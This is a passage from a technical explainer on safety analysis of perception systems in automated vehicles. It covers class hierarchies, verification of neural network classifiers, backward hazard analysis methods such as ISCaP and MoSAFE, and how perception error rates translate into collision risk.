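For λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, this limit is 9.5%. With imperfect perception, the aim is a weaker guarantee, which covers only the next action and assumes perfect perception afterwards. This guarantee also depends on new images resembling the labelled ones, but a shielded vehicle may visit different places from the vehicle that recorded those images because it drives more cautiously.

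*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to the space around a vehicle. It limits the cumulative probability that the vehicle keeps a smaller envelope than it would need with full knowledge of its surroundings. Lowering the limit makes the envelope larger, so developers can see how much more road space the vehicle takes up for each reduction in risk.

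### Two errors instead of seventy

At the top of the six-class hierarchy, the classifier reports only "something" or "nothing", so it can make only two errors: missing an object or reporting a phantom one. Across 81 situations, this gives 162 cases, which one analyst could complete in 27 hours instead of 945. At 3,000 examples per situation, the team needs 243,000 test objects instead of almost 1.5 million, plus another 243,000 empty scenes to test for phantom objects.

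However, the vehicle must treat every cone as a person who might step into the road. Driving past 500 m of cones at 20 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 90 seconds instead of 36. The cautious action may also be unsafe on a motorway, where slowing down for each piece of debris on the hard shoulder could cause rear-end collisions.

### Splitting a class only where necessary

Refinement starts from this coarse analysis. The analyst splits a superclass into more detailed classes only if they cannot show that any single action is safe for every class in it, or if the shared action reduces performance too much.

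Suppose treating everything alike does little harm in the 27 low-speed situations. In the other 54, the analyst splits "something" into the three superclasses. In nine of those 54, perhaps those near side paths, braking for every vulnerable road user is too disruptive, so the analyst separates pedestrians from cyclists. The counts below leave out under-classifications because the planner's rule already makes them safe.

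| Situations | Classes distinguished | Errors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | something | 2 | 54 |
| 45 | vulnerable road user, vehicle, static object | 13 | 585 |
| 9 | pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, static object | 24 | 216 |

The total is 855 cases, 15% of the original list, or about 18 working days.

These savings are valid only if the planner ignores any detail that the analysis did not use. In the 27 situations at low speed, the classifier may still report "debris", but the planner has to treat it as "something". If a developer later lets the planner use the finer label to save a few seconds, misclassifying a pedestrian as debris becomes dangerous again, and no row of the table covers that error.

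A split helps only if the classifier can tell the new classes apart. At the side path, the planner has a safe action for pedestrians and one for cyclists, so separating them solves the problem, provided the classifier can distinguish them reliably in the dark.

### Verifying a network against a hierarchy

Abstraction can also make it easier to prove something about the network itself. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) builds on abstract interpretation, an established technique that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The program gives each pixel a small interval and passes the intervals through the network to get an interval for each class's score. The true scores always lie inside these intervals, but the intervals may be wider than necessary.

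The network chooses the class with the highest score. If "stop sign" scores between 1 and 3 and "yield sign" between 2 and 4, either could be chosen, so an ordinary verifier can't yet determine the class. It can divide the input into smaller regions and try again, which may take exponentially long, or stop and return "unknown".

Marzari and colleagues collect all classes that could still have the highest score and check whether they fall within one permitted group. In their example, a network has five outputs, of which 2, 3 and 5 are safe, 1 is tolerable and 4 is unsafe. Output 4 scores between −11 and −0.5, while output 2 always scores at least 3.5, so output 4 can never have the highest score. The other four remain possible, and because they include the merely tolerable output 1, the program cannot prove the network safe for this input. It can prove that the unsafe output is never selected,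 so the result is "abstract safe".

They test the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, at three levels:

- C1 consists of the exact classes.
- C2 has four groups: mammals, other animals, land vehicles and other vehicles.
- C3 distinguishes only animals from vehicles.

Confusing a cat with a dog is an error at C1 but acceptable at C2, whereas confusing a cat with a car is unacceptable at every level. The study allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255 or 2/255 of its range, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image. For 50 images, the results were:

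| Largest pixel change | Level | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | C1 | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | C2 | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | C3 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | C1 | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | C2 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | C3 | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

The number of images proved safe at the exact level does not change. With the larger pixel change, 23 images are unsafe or unresolved at C1, compared with five at C3. Timeouts fall from twelve to four because the verifier can stop as soon as all remaining candidates belong to one group. In the worst case, the calculation is as hard as before.

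These robustness proofs show that small changes to a given image do not move the result out of its group. They do not cover images outside the test, and a change of 2/255 is far smaller than the effect of fog or dusk. They also do not show how a vehicle would respond. Marzari and colleagues place stop and yield signs in one group of safety-critical signs. Mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign delays the vehicle by a few seconds, but the reverse error could send it across a junction without stopping. The paper suggests using such a result to trigger a fallback, such as stopping at both signs, which again gives the planner an action that is safe for the whole group.

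### Planner conditions that tolerate wrong labels

A planner can also make better use of unreliable labels by combining many of them. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) consider the conditions a planner checks before a risky manoeuvre. Their perception system divides the surroundings into a grid and labels what occupies each cell. Before swerving around an obstacle into the oncoming lane, the vehicle must establish that the manoeuvre is both necessary and safe.

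The first part is true if any relevant cell in the vehicle's own lane contains an obstacle. "Obstacle" covers bins, tyres, debris and parked or slow cars, so confusing a tyre with debris doesn't affect whether the first part is true.

Fränzle and Hein then use facts about the world to rewrite such conditions. If every flat obstacle large enough to matter covers at least six of the 15 cells ahead, "at least one cell reports an obstacle" and "at least six cells report an obstacle" are equivalent under perfect perception, but they behave very differently when the classifier makes errors. In the calculation below, the classifier detects an obstacle in an occupied cell 85% of the time, reports one in an empty cell 20% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The real obstacle covers exactly six cells.

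| Cells that must report an obstacle | False alarm on an empty road | Detection of a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

If the vehicle requires six cells to report an obstacle, it detects obstacles about as often as a single cell would, with less than a third as many false alarms. That suits the first part of the condition, where a false alarm could send the vehicle into the oncoming lane for no reason. The second part requires that no pedestrian, car or motorcycle is in the way, and missing one could be fatal. The planner needs a different threshold for this part because, with the same error rates, a six-cell threshold would miss an object 17% of the time, while a one-cell threshold would miss it about twice in a million.

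To find the best version of the condition automatically, Fränzle and Hein list the combinations of cells that cannot occur. The planner may treat each of these as true or false without changing what the condition means. An optimisation program finds the values that maximise correct detections while keeping false alarms below a set limit. The full list doubles in length with each added cell and becomes impractical well beyond 20 cells, so they propose combining symmetrical entries. They had not yet reported experiments.

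The calculated gains depend heavily on the cells' errors being independent. Neighbouring cells show parts of the same scene, so a patch of wet asphalt that looks like an obstacle in one will probably look like an obstacle in the next. If all 15 cells always erred together, the false alarm rate would be 20% for every threshold.

Some wrong labels cause the condition to allow a manoeuvre it should block. In the example, the planner checks for pedestrians up to 20 cells ahead, cars up to 40 and motorcycles up to 60, so a motorcycle 50 cells away that is classified as a pedestrian would not block the manoeuvre. Checking for any road user within 60 cells would prevent this, but the vehicle would then also wait for pedestrians who are too far away to matter. Unlike the rewriting by Fränzle and Hein, this broader check changes the meaning of the condition and is a true abstraction.

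### Classes that look alike and classes that are equally dangerous

A safety hierarchy should group objects that need the same action, but a classifier tends to confuse objects that look alike, and these often need different actions. A crouching person can look like a bin bag, for example, but "pedestrian" and "debris" share only the root of the six-class tree. If the classifier cannot distinguish them, it has to report "something", and the planner gets no benefit from the levels in between.

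Salay and Czarnecki argue that this mismatch is unavoidable. In their view, a person counts as a cyclist because they ride and propel a wheeled machine, not because of how they look. Someone on a recumbent cycle looks unlike most cyclists, while a person pushing a bicycle looks much like a cyclist. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a network trained only on images can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it receives.

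One remedy is to report the set "pedestrian or debris" without forcing it into the tree. The planner then looks for an action that is safe for both classes and does not have to consider trucks. This increases the number of possible reports from ten to 63, but the analyst does not have to examine the extra reports that contain the true class, because the planner's rule covers them.

Developers can also build the hierarchy around consequences. The class "lane obstruction" includes a mattress and a parked truck, which look different but both block the road. Marzari and colleagues do something similar in a simulation of a robot that follows a person, ranking the robot's movements with strict speed limits for "safe" and looser ones for "abstract safe". When the person walked towards the robot, its behaviour remained abstract safe with a bright patch in the image or random noise, but became unsafe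 with blacked-out pixels. A verifier limited to "safe" and "unsafe" would have classified all three cases as unsafe.

A class may also need more than one parent. In the CIFAR-10 hierarchy, "horse" belongs to both mammals and land vehicles, presumably because people ride horses. Mistaking a horse for a car therefore counts as acceptable, even though a horse may bolt when a vehicle passes close by. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy reflects the analyst's judgement.

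The harm from a poor hierarchy depends on how the team uses it. If the planner always takes an action that is safe for every class in the reported group, a badly chosen group makes the vehicle slow but not dangerous. But if the team declares errors within a group acceptable without restricting the planner in this way, the analysis can miss a confusion between classes that leads to a fatal accident.

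Assuming the most vulnerable class is also unreliable. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when there is no time to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, it may be safest to assume a pedestrian, because this leads to more conservative behaviour. At the side path, that assumption caused the collision. The planner has to check both possibilities, because assuming the slower road user sometimes allows the vehicle to keep going.

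## Working backward from hazards to the errors that cause them

In an FMEA over classes, the analyst has to work through many harmless errors to find the dangerous ones. In a backward analysis, the analyst starts with a dangerous vehicle behaviour and looks for the perception errors that could produce it, so errors that contribute to no dangerous behaviour never enter the analysis.

The first step, as in a HARA, does not involve the classifier. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does not yet specify the cause of a dangerous behaviour at this point. If a vehicle brakes too little behind a stopped car, the collision is the same whether the cause was a software fault or a missed detection. Rain can make such a failure more likely, but it does not change the consequences.

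Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 m ahead, and the dangerous behaviour is braking too late. With half a second of reaction time and full braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 19 m to stop. It can hold its speed for the first 21 m, which takes 1.5 seconds. At ten images a second, the planner can receive 15 wrong reports in a row and still stop in time if the next one is correct. If the planner holds its speed only for "cone", "debris", "static object" or "nothing", the dangerous errors are runs of at least 16 such reports. A single line of the analysis covers all 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different runs of 16.

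Working backward also helps with errors that are dangerous only in combination. In an earlier example, the vehicle steered around phantom debris and hit a cyclist it had failed to detect. An analyst who starts with "the vehicle steers into an occupied lane" has to explain why the planner would leave its lane and why it would treat the next lane as free, which leads to both the phantom debris and the undetected cyclist.

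### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use backward analysis to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They point to an earlier template whose sample claims are that vehicles have at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), is meant to supply this link.

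ISCaP is based on hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a scenario in which some behaviour of the vehicle would cause a crash with the set of all misperception sequences that would cause that behaviour. For example, a vehicle waiting to turn left may start its turn when an oncoming car is too close, because perception missed the car or misjudged its position or speed.

Two patterns can overlap, for example when a vehicle approaches a stopped car just as a pedestrian steps into the road. To avoid counting the same crash twice, Salay and colleagues replace overlapping patterns i and j with three new ones:

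- scenarios i and j together, with the misperceptions of either pattern;
- scenario i without j, with the misperceptions of i;
- scenario j without i, with the misperceptions of j.

(The paper also prints the misperceptions of i in the last pattern, apparently by mistake.) The patterns are now disjoint, meaning each drive belongs to at most one, so the analyst can add their rates.

Splitting overlapping patterns into separate ones can bring back the combinatorial explosion. If ten scenarios can all overlap, they produce up to 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 separate patterns. A team that needs only an upper limit can skip the split and add the rates of the overlapping patterns. This counts some crashes more than once, but the total will never understate the rate of the crashes that the patterns cover.

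### Dividing the permitted risk

Let γ be the highest acceptable probability of a crash caused by misperception. ISCaP divides it among the patterns and a residual:

γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + … ≤ γ,

where γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the limits for the individual patterns, and γ_res is the allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. The probability of a crash under one pattern is the product of three factors:

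P(crash, given the scenario and misperceptions) × P(misperceptions, given the scenario) × P(scenario).

The table below divides an invented limit of 100 crashes per billion kilometres. It assumes that every hazardous sequence of misperceptions ends in a crash.

| Dangerous behaviour | Permitted crashes per billion km | Scenario occurs | Permitted frequency of the misperceptions in that scenario |
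|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake for a vulnerable road user | 40 | every 2 km | 8 in 100 million |
| Does not brake for a stopped vehicle | 30 | every 500 m | 1.5 in 100 million |
| Steers into an occupied lane | 20 | every 100 km | 200 in 100 million |
| Anything else | 10 | unknown | unknown |

The detector has to meet a much stricter requirement for stopped vehicles than for lane changes, mainly because it encounters stopped vehicles 200 times as often. Speed and location matter too. In the model used by *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure does more harm in free driving than at intersections when the vehicle is moving fast, but less when it is moving slowly. The study recommends improving perception for fast free driving first.

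Salay and colleagues also divide each pattern by conditions that affect perception but not the vehicle's movement, such as lighting or the colour of an object. They multiply the misperception rate under each condition by how often the condition occurs, then add the results. Even a short list of patterns can therefore require many tests, since ten patterns under eight conditions need 80 test sets. Any unlisted condition counts as normal driving, so if nobody has listed low sun, its effect is hidden in the average.

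### A stopped car ahead

The case study covers one pattern in detail. A vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 m behind it, though the vehicle can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². The detector is PointPillars, the laser-based detector from the nuScenes comparison, and it processes ten scans a second. A tracker keeps a record of each detected car and drops it only after the detector has missed the car in nine consecutive scans.

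Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds. It begins 19.65 m from the stopped car, and the vehicle accelerates throughout. The interruption spans five scans, and the tracker compensates for another nine, so the detector has to miss the car at least 14 times. The longest approach takes 55 scans. The pattern is therefore 14 or more misses in 55 scans, consecutive or not. The study assumes that all such sequences end in a crash, although some are harmless, such as two separate runs of nine misses.

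The test data come from KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather. A scene counts as crowded if it has more than ten objects within 40 m.

| Scene | Test scans | Measured miss rate | Upper limit at 99% confidence | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 scans, using the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

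The probability, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. With one approach every 500 m, the limit for this pattern is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second of driving, which permits about one crash every 5,000 km.

Almost 90% of this figure comes from crowded scenes. The measured miss rate was lower there, but with only 67 scans, the upper limit is far above the measured rate. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded scans and again measured 4.5%, the limit for the whole pattern would have been almost 90% lower without any change to the detector.

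The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. If the detector missed one in 1,000 stopped cars throughout the approach, the pattern would occur in at least 0.1% of approaches, ten times the calculated limit.

### Error sequences in MoSAFE

Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the same idea to all the modules of a driving system in their method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE). SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. The method begins with dangerous behaviours of the whole vehicle, which analysts find with HAZOP guidewords. For an automated speed control, these behaviours include interrupted, insufficient or excessive braking and unintended acceleration.

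The main example is interrupted braking. A vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. The planner brakes at 1 m/s² to stop 5 m short of it. If something interrupts the braking, the planner brakes harder afterwards, up to 8 m/s². The consequences depend on how long the interruptions last in total:

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
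|---|---|---|
| under 1.97 s | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The approach lasts up to 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. Braking could fail in any combination of these steps, which gives 2^150 (about 10^45) possible sequences. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid examining them one by one with a theorem, which they state without proof, that a single interruption can be at least as harmful as several shorter ones with the same total length. The analyst therefore only has to count the interrupted steps. Fewer than 19 cannot cause a collision in this model, and fewer than 36 cannot cause one of severity S3.

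Counting steps overstates the danger of some sequences. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, which is severity S1, but their total length puts them in the group that may reach S3.

### From late braking to missed detections

The next task is to find out which detector errors could interrupt the braking. MoSAFE does this with weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition for a behaviour is the broadest condition on a module's input that produces it, so it includes every input sequence that leads to the behaviour and no others. The analyst calculates it for the planner first, then asks what could make the preceding module produce that input. For a collision caused by interrupted braking, the derivation has two lines:

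1. Planner: braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps ⇔ tracker reports no vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps.
2. Tracker: tracker reports no vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps ⇒ detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 images.

The first line holds in both directions because, in this model, the planner fails to brake exactly when the tracker reports no vehicle. The second holds in only one direction. Every step without a tracked vehicle requires a miss, because the tracker never loses a vehicle that the detector has just found, but 19 scattered misses may have no effect, because the tracker bridges short gaps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set a limit on all sequences with at least 19 misses instead of calculating the exact condition for the tracker. These sequences include every dangerous one and some harmless ones.

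The derivation stops at the detector because nobody can calculate which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle. Developers instead test how often the error pattern occurs with different vehicles, roads and weather. ISO 21448 also calls for them to identify the conditions that trigger the errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be impossible and is not needed to estimate the risk. A team can measure how often the detector fails in fog without proving that the fog caused the failures, although knowing the cause would help correct them.

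A planner may also receive a wrong speed. In the model, underestimating the vehicle's own speed by 7% reduces braking by 14%, but the vehicle stops less than 2.5 cm beyond its target. Larger errors can be dangerous, so the analyst adds them to a fault tree alongside missed detections. If both kinds of error are rare and independent, the probability of dangerous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

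Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to that vehicle, it predicted that 16 missed images would be safe if the tracker had already registered the obstacle. In the simulator, 23 consecutive misses caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model was more cautious mainly because it assumed that the vehicle would accelerate as hard as possible during an interruption.

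They then define the dangerous pattern as 24 or more misses in 56 images. This gives up part of the guarantee, because only simulation supports treating 17 to 23 misses as safe. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of 3%. The choice of threshold greatly affects the calculated risk. If misses were independent and occurred in 6.7% of images, raising the threshold from 17 to 24 would make the pattern more than two million times less likely.

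### Errors outside every pattern

A backward analysis does not show that the errors it leaves out are harmless. ISCaP puts crashes that no pattern covers under a residual claim, which needs its own evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. These scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so a team could base its patterns on them and its residual allowance on the remaining 0.6%.

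That share comes from human drivers and may not apply to automated vehicles. If unlisted scenarios caused 5% of an automated vehicle's crashes, the allowance would be about eight times too small. The team also has to convert the percentage into a crash rate before adding it to the limits for the patterns. The case study does not quantify the residual because it examines only one pattern, so it produces a limit for one type of crash but not for the detector as a whole.

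Even a complete list of scenarios is not enough, because the pattern for a scenario may omit some of the errors that could cause a crash in it. The case study covers only missed detections. Perception might also place the stopped car in the next lane or report that it is moving, and either error could make the planner stop braking, but the study assumes that neither happens. The scenario would still look fully covered on a list that includes stopped vehicles. ISCaP therefore requires a separate claim that no crash caused by misperception can occur in the scenario unless the pattern occurs.

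In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyze a mathematical model of a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. They first check that the controller is safe with perfect perception. A program then works backward from states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and removes every sequence of network outputs that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption under which the system is safe. The program finds every dangerous sequence in the model, so the analyst does not have to think of them.

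The assumption can also serve as a monitor during operation. However, the monitor may have access only to the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position, so it has to be stricter and may reject harmless outputs. The guarantee also depends on the model, so a guarantee derived for a dry taxiway does not apply to a slippery one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives up the strict guarantee and assigns a probability to each network output in each state, much as Badithela and colleagues did with their confusion matrix.

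### How teams look for forgotten patterns

With ISCaP, a team can simulate randomly chosen drives and check that every crash caused by misperception contains the expected pattern. If the vehicle hits the stopped car after only six misses, the team has overlooked something. Finding no such crash is weaker evidence, because after 3,000 simulated approaches without one, the team could say with 95% confidence only that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of approaches. That is ten times the limit the case study calculates for the pattern itself, so the team also needs an analysis such as a fault tree or FMEA. To find conditions that disturb perception, Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, which applies guidewords to the steps of computer vision.

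In MoSAFE, analysts use guidewords to find dangerous behaviours, and road tests can reveal scenarios missing from existing lists. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also suggest programs that search a simulation for collisions and so expose errors in the model. They have applied the method to six scenarios involving braking, acceleration and failure to yield, and leave dangerous steering, such as swerving into a cyclist, to future research.

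The derivation also fails if a driving system consists mainly of neural networks, because people cannot interpret the data its parts pass to each other. *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts STPA to such end-to-end systems. It treats training as a control action and lists poor detection of small obstacles, such as motorway debris, as one way training can go wrong. This identifies a weakness for developers to correct, but not how many missed images the vehicle can tolerate.

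### After a change to the system

Retraining the detector does not change the patterns in ISCaP. The team runs the new detector on the existing test sets and recalculates the limits.

A new planner or tracker can change the patterns themselves. If the tracker in the case study dropped a car after five misses instead of nine, ten misses would be enough to cause a crash. At the upper limit of 6.7% per scan, this pattern would occur about 280 times as often, even with the same detector. In MoSAFE, the limits on interrupted braking would still hold after a change to the tracker, but the team would have to repeat the second line of the derivation. If the planner's braking rules changed, the team would have to redo the whole analysis.

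Adding an object class usually takes less work in a backward analysis than in a forward table. If developers add "e-scooter rider" as a third vulnerable road user, the forward table's list of 70 errors grows by 18, which adds 1,458 cases across the 81 situations. A backward analysis may already cover the new class under the scenario "vulnerable road user ahead". The analyst still has to recalculate how many wrong reports the vehicle can tolerate, because a scooter may reach the lane much sooner than a pedestrian. The team also has to add scooters to the test data, or the measured error rate will not include them.

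## Discarding cases that are impossible, dominated or improbable

Grouping and abstraction merge cases, so each case still belongs to some row of the analysis. Pruning removes cases, and the analyst has to justify each removal. The strongest justification is that the case cannot occur. A weaker one is that another case in the analysis is at least as bad, and the weakest is that the case is too rare or too mild to matter.

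### Combinations that cannot occur

In nine of the 81 situations in the six-class example, the vehicle is driving above 70 km/h on a residential street. If a speed limiter prevents this, the analyst can delete those nine. Combining the remaining 72 situations with the 16 groups of errors that change the safe actions gives 1,152 cases instead of 1,296.

However, the limiter has to know which street the vehicle is on. If the vehicle wrongly locates itself on a main road, it may drive past houses at 80 km/h, and the situations excluded as impossible can occur. An exclusion is safe only if it would still hold when perception is wrong. A legal ban is not enough to justify an exclusion either. Pedestrians are banned from motorways, but people do get out of broken-down cars there.

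Analysts can also easily mistake an unrecorded combination for an impossible one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes driving with eight states, which combine fast or slow, braking or not braking, and at an intersection or between intersections. Pairing each state with each of the other seven gives 56 transitions, seven of which never occurred in the recordings. Some of those seven are physically impossible, since a slow car that is braking cannot suddenly become fast.

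Another four transitions occurred only one to four times. One of these, a fast car starting to brake within an intersection, is clearly possible and may well be dangerous, but the recordings contain only two cases of it. A random half of the data would have had a one-in-four chance of containing neither, so an analyst who had only that half and deleted every transition with a count of zero could have deleted this one.

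### Keeping only the worst speed and distance

A dominated case is never worse than another case that stays in the analysis. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian late, then brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second. The speed at impact depends on the distance at which it first detects the pedestrian:

| Distance at first detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
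| 19 m or more | no collision |
| 15 m | 29 km/h |
| 10 m | 43 km/h |
| under 7 m | 50 km/h |

When the system misses an object, the impact never gets milder as the distance shrinks or the vehicle's speed rises. The analyst can therefore keep "near, high speed" and discard the other eight combinations of speed and distance. "High" needs an upper limit, such as a top speed of 130 km/h, because otherwise there is no worst case to rate.

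If each of the 16 groups has one worst combination of speed and distance, only road type and visibility still vary. That leaves nine situations per group instead of 81, or 16 × 9 = 144 cases in total. At ten minutes each, one analyst could complete them in three working days.

The worst combination differs between errors. A phantom object in an empty lane cannot be hit, so the danger comes from the vehicle behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h when the automated one brakes for a phantom at 8 m/s² until it stops. The driver behind brakes equally hard, but one second later:

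| Gap to the vehicle behind | Difference in speed at first impact |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 14 km/h |
| 10 m | 29 km/h |
| 30 m | no collision |

The smallest gap behind is not the worst, because the vehicles touch before their speeds have diverged much. An analyst who chose it would underestimate the harm. The distance to the phantom matters only because it affects how hard the planner brakes, and none of the four factors in the example describes the gap behind. The analyst has to add that gap as a factor or assume its worst value. If each of the four phantom groups needs two gaps because neither is clearly worse, the total rises from 144 to 180 cases.

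How long the phantom lasts matters too. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a one-second phantom at 130 km/h can cause severe or fatal injuries only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away.

The case that stays in the analysis must also take over the frequency of the cases it replaces. Suppose a vehicle fails to detect nine pedestrians in ten million hours on main roads in clear weather, and only one in ten of these misses occurs near the pedestrian at high speed. If the remaining case keeps only its own frequency, 90% of the misses disappear from the calculation. If it takes the full frequency, the analysis overstates the risk because it treats every miss as if it had happened at the worst speed and distance. If the result exceeds the permitted risk, the analyst can split the case again.

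### Why a cut-off for each case is unsafe

Dominance says nothing about how often a case occurs. To shorten the list further, a team might discard every case expected to cause a severe collision less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each of these cases is negligible by itself. But if there are 10,000 of them, each just below the cut-off, together they cause up to

10,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁴ severe collisions per hour,

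or one every 10,000 hours. From German accident statistics, Oboril and colleagues calculate that human drivers on motorways have a collision with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours. The discarded cases alone would make the automated vehicle 13 times as dangerous.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power plants and other systems with very many possible accident sequences, offers a remedy. It limits the sum of the discarded risks instead of each one separately. If rᵢ is an upper limit on the rate of case i, and ε is the total the team is willing to discard, then

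sum of rᵢ over all discarded cases ≤ ε.

The team sorts the cases by rate and discards the lowest first until the discarded rates add up to ε. This sum counts towards the residual risk. It is a valid upper limit even if some cases overlap, because adding their rates counts the shared collisions twice.

In the earlier division of permitted crashes, the allowance for crashes outside every pattern was 10 per billion kilometres, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 50 km/h. Even if the team used the whole allowance for discarded cases, it could drop only 50 cases with rates of 10⁻⁸ per hour each. It could drop far more if most were negligible, since 9,000 cases at 10⁻¹¹ per hour each add up to 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

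Analysts have to group related cases before applying any cut-off. Suppose the vehicle hits a pedestrian it failed to detect 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. As one group, this case is 50 times a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Split evenly over 81 situations, it becomes 81 cases of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ each, and the cut-off removes them all. As with the exposure ratings, splitting the rows makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

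A limit on the sum prevents this, but the team still needs to group situations because there is too little test data for each one. If the team spreads the 2,000 test pedestrians over 81 situations, the upper limit on the error rate is about 11% even in a situation where testing found no errors, and averaging the 81 limits does not lower that figure. Pooling all 2,000 pedestrians lowers the limit for reports of "debris" to about 0.5%, provided the test set has the same mix of situations as the road.

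A team also needs a separate allowance for each level of severity. With a single allowance, it could use it all up on cases that cause bruises, or discard the few cases that cause deaths because they are rare by comparison.

### From perception errors to collisions

To apply such a limit, a team needs collision rates, but a test of the classifier gives only error rates. Many errors cause no collision because the situation is not dangerous at that moment or because a later part of the system compensates. Engineers call this masking. Oboril and colleagues distinguish errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is (type 1) from those that make it look safer (type 2). For each type, they multiply the error rate λ by p, the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision:

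collision rate = λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂.

They count a type 2 error only if it makes the planner judge an unsafe distance to be safe. The perceived distance must be greater than the required safe distance, and the true distance must be smaller. In the earlier example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs a gap of 23 m behind a stationary car. If the car is 20 m away, reporting it as 22 m away does not count, but reporting it as 24 m away does.

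For motorways, they estimate p₂ from HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements that a drone filmed over German motorways. A situation is dangerous if the vehicle in front is braking, or if it is slower and less than five seconds away. The calculation covers only missed vehicles:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
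| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%. The paper prints 0.176 for this sum at one point, but its requirements use 0.199. Exposure therefore removes about 80% of the misses, which is far too little to justify discarding the case of missed vehicles. If severe collisions are to occur no more than once in a million hours, perception may miss a vehicle in this way only once in 200,000 hours.

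Oboril and colleagues then apply the model to PointPillars, the laser-based detector from the earlier case studies. In 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three severe misses, lasting 17 images in total. Counting each image as a separate error gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error gives a collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that the model ignores how long errors last and that PointPillars is an academic detector using one kind of sensor. They also tested it on recordings from a different dataset because no large enough motorway dataset was available.

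Multiplying the two figures is correct only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. Suppose spray covers the road 10% of the time, raising the miss probability from 0.1% to 1% and the share of dangerous situations from 15% to 40%. Multiplying the overall averages gives a 0.033% probability that a miss and a dangerous situation occur together, but the true figure is 0.054%, over 60% higher. Calculating each condition separately solves the problem, provided the team knows which conditions matter. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted perception errors into a driving system in simulation and found a complex relationship between the probability of an error and the risk of an accident. A team therefore cannot assume that halving the error rate halves the risk.

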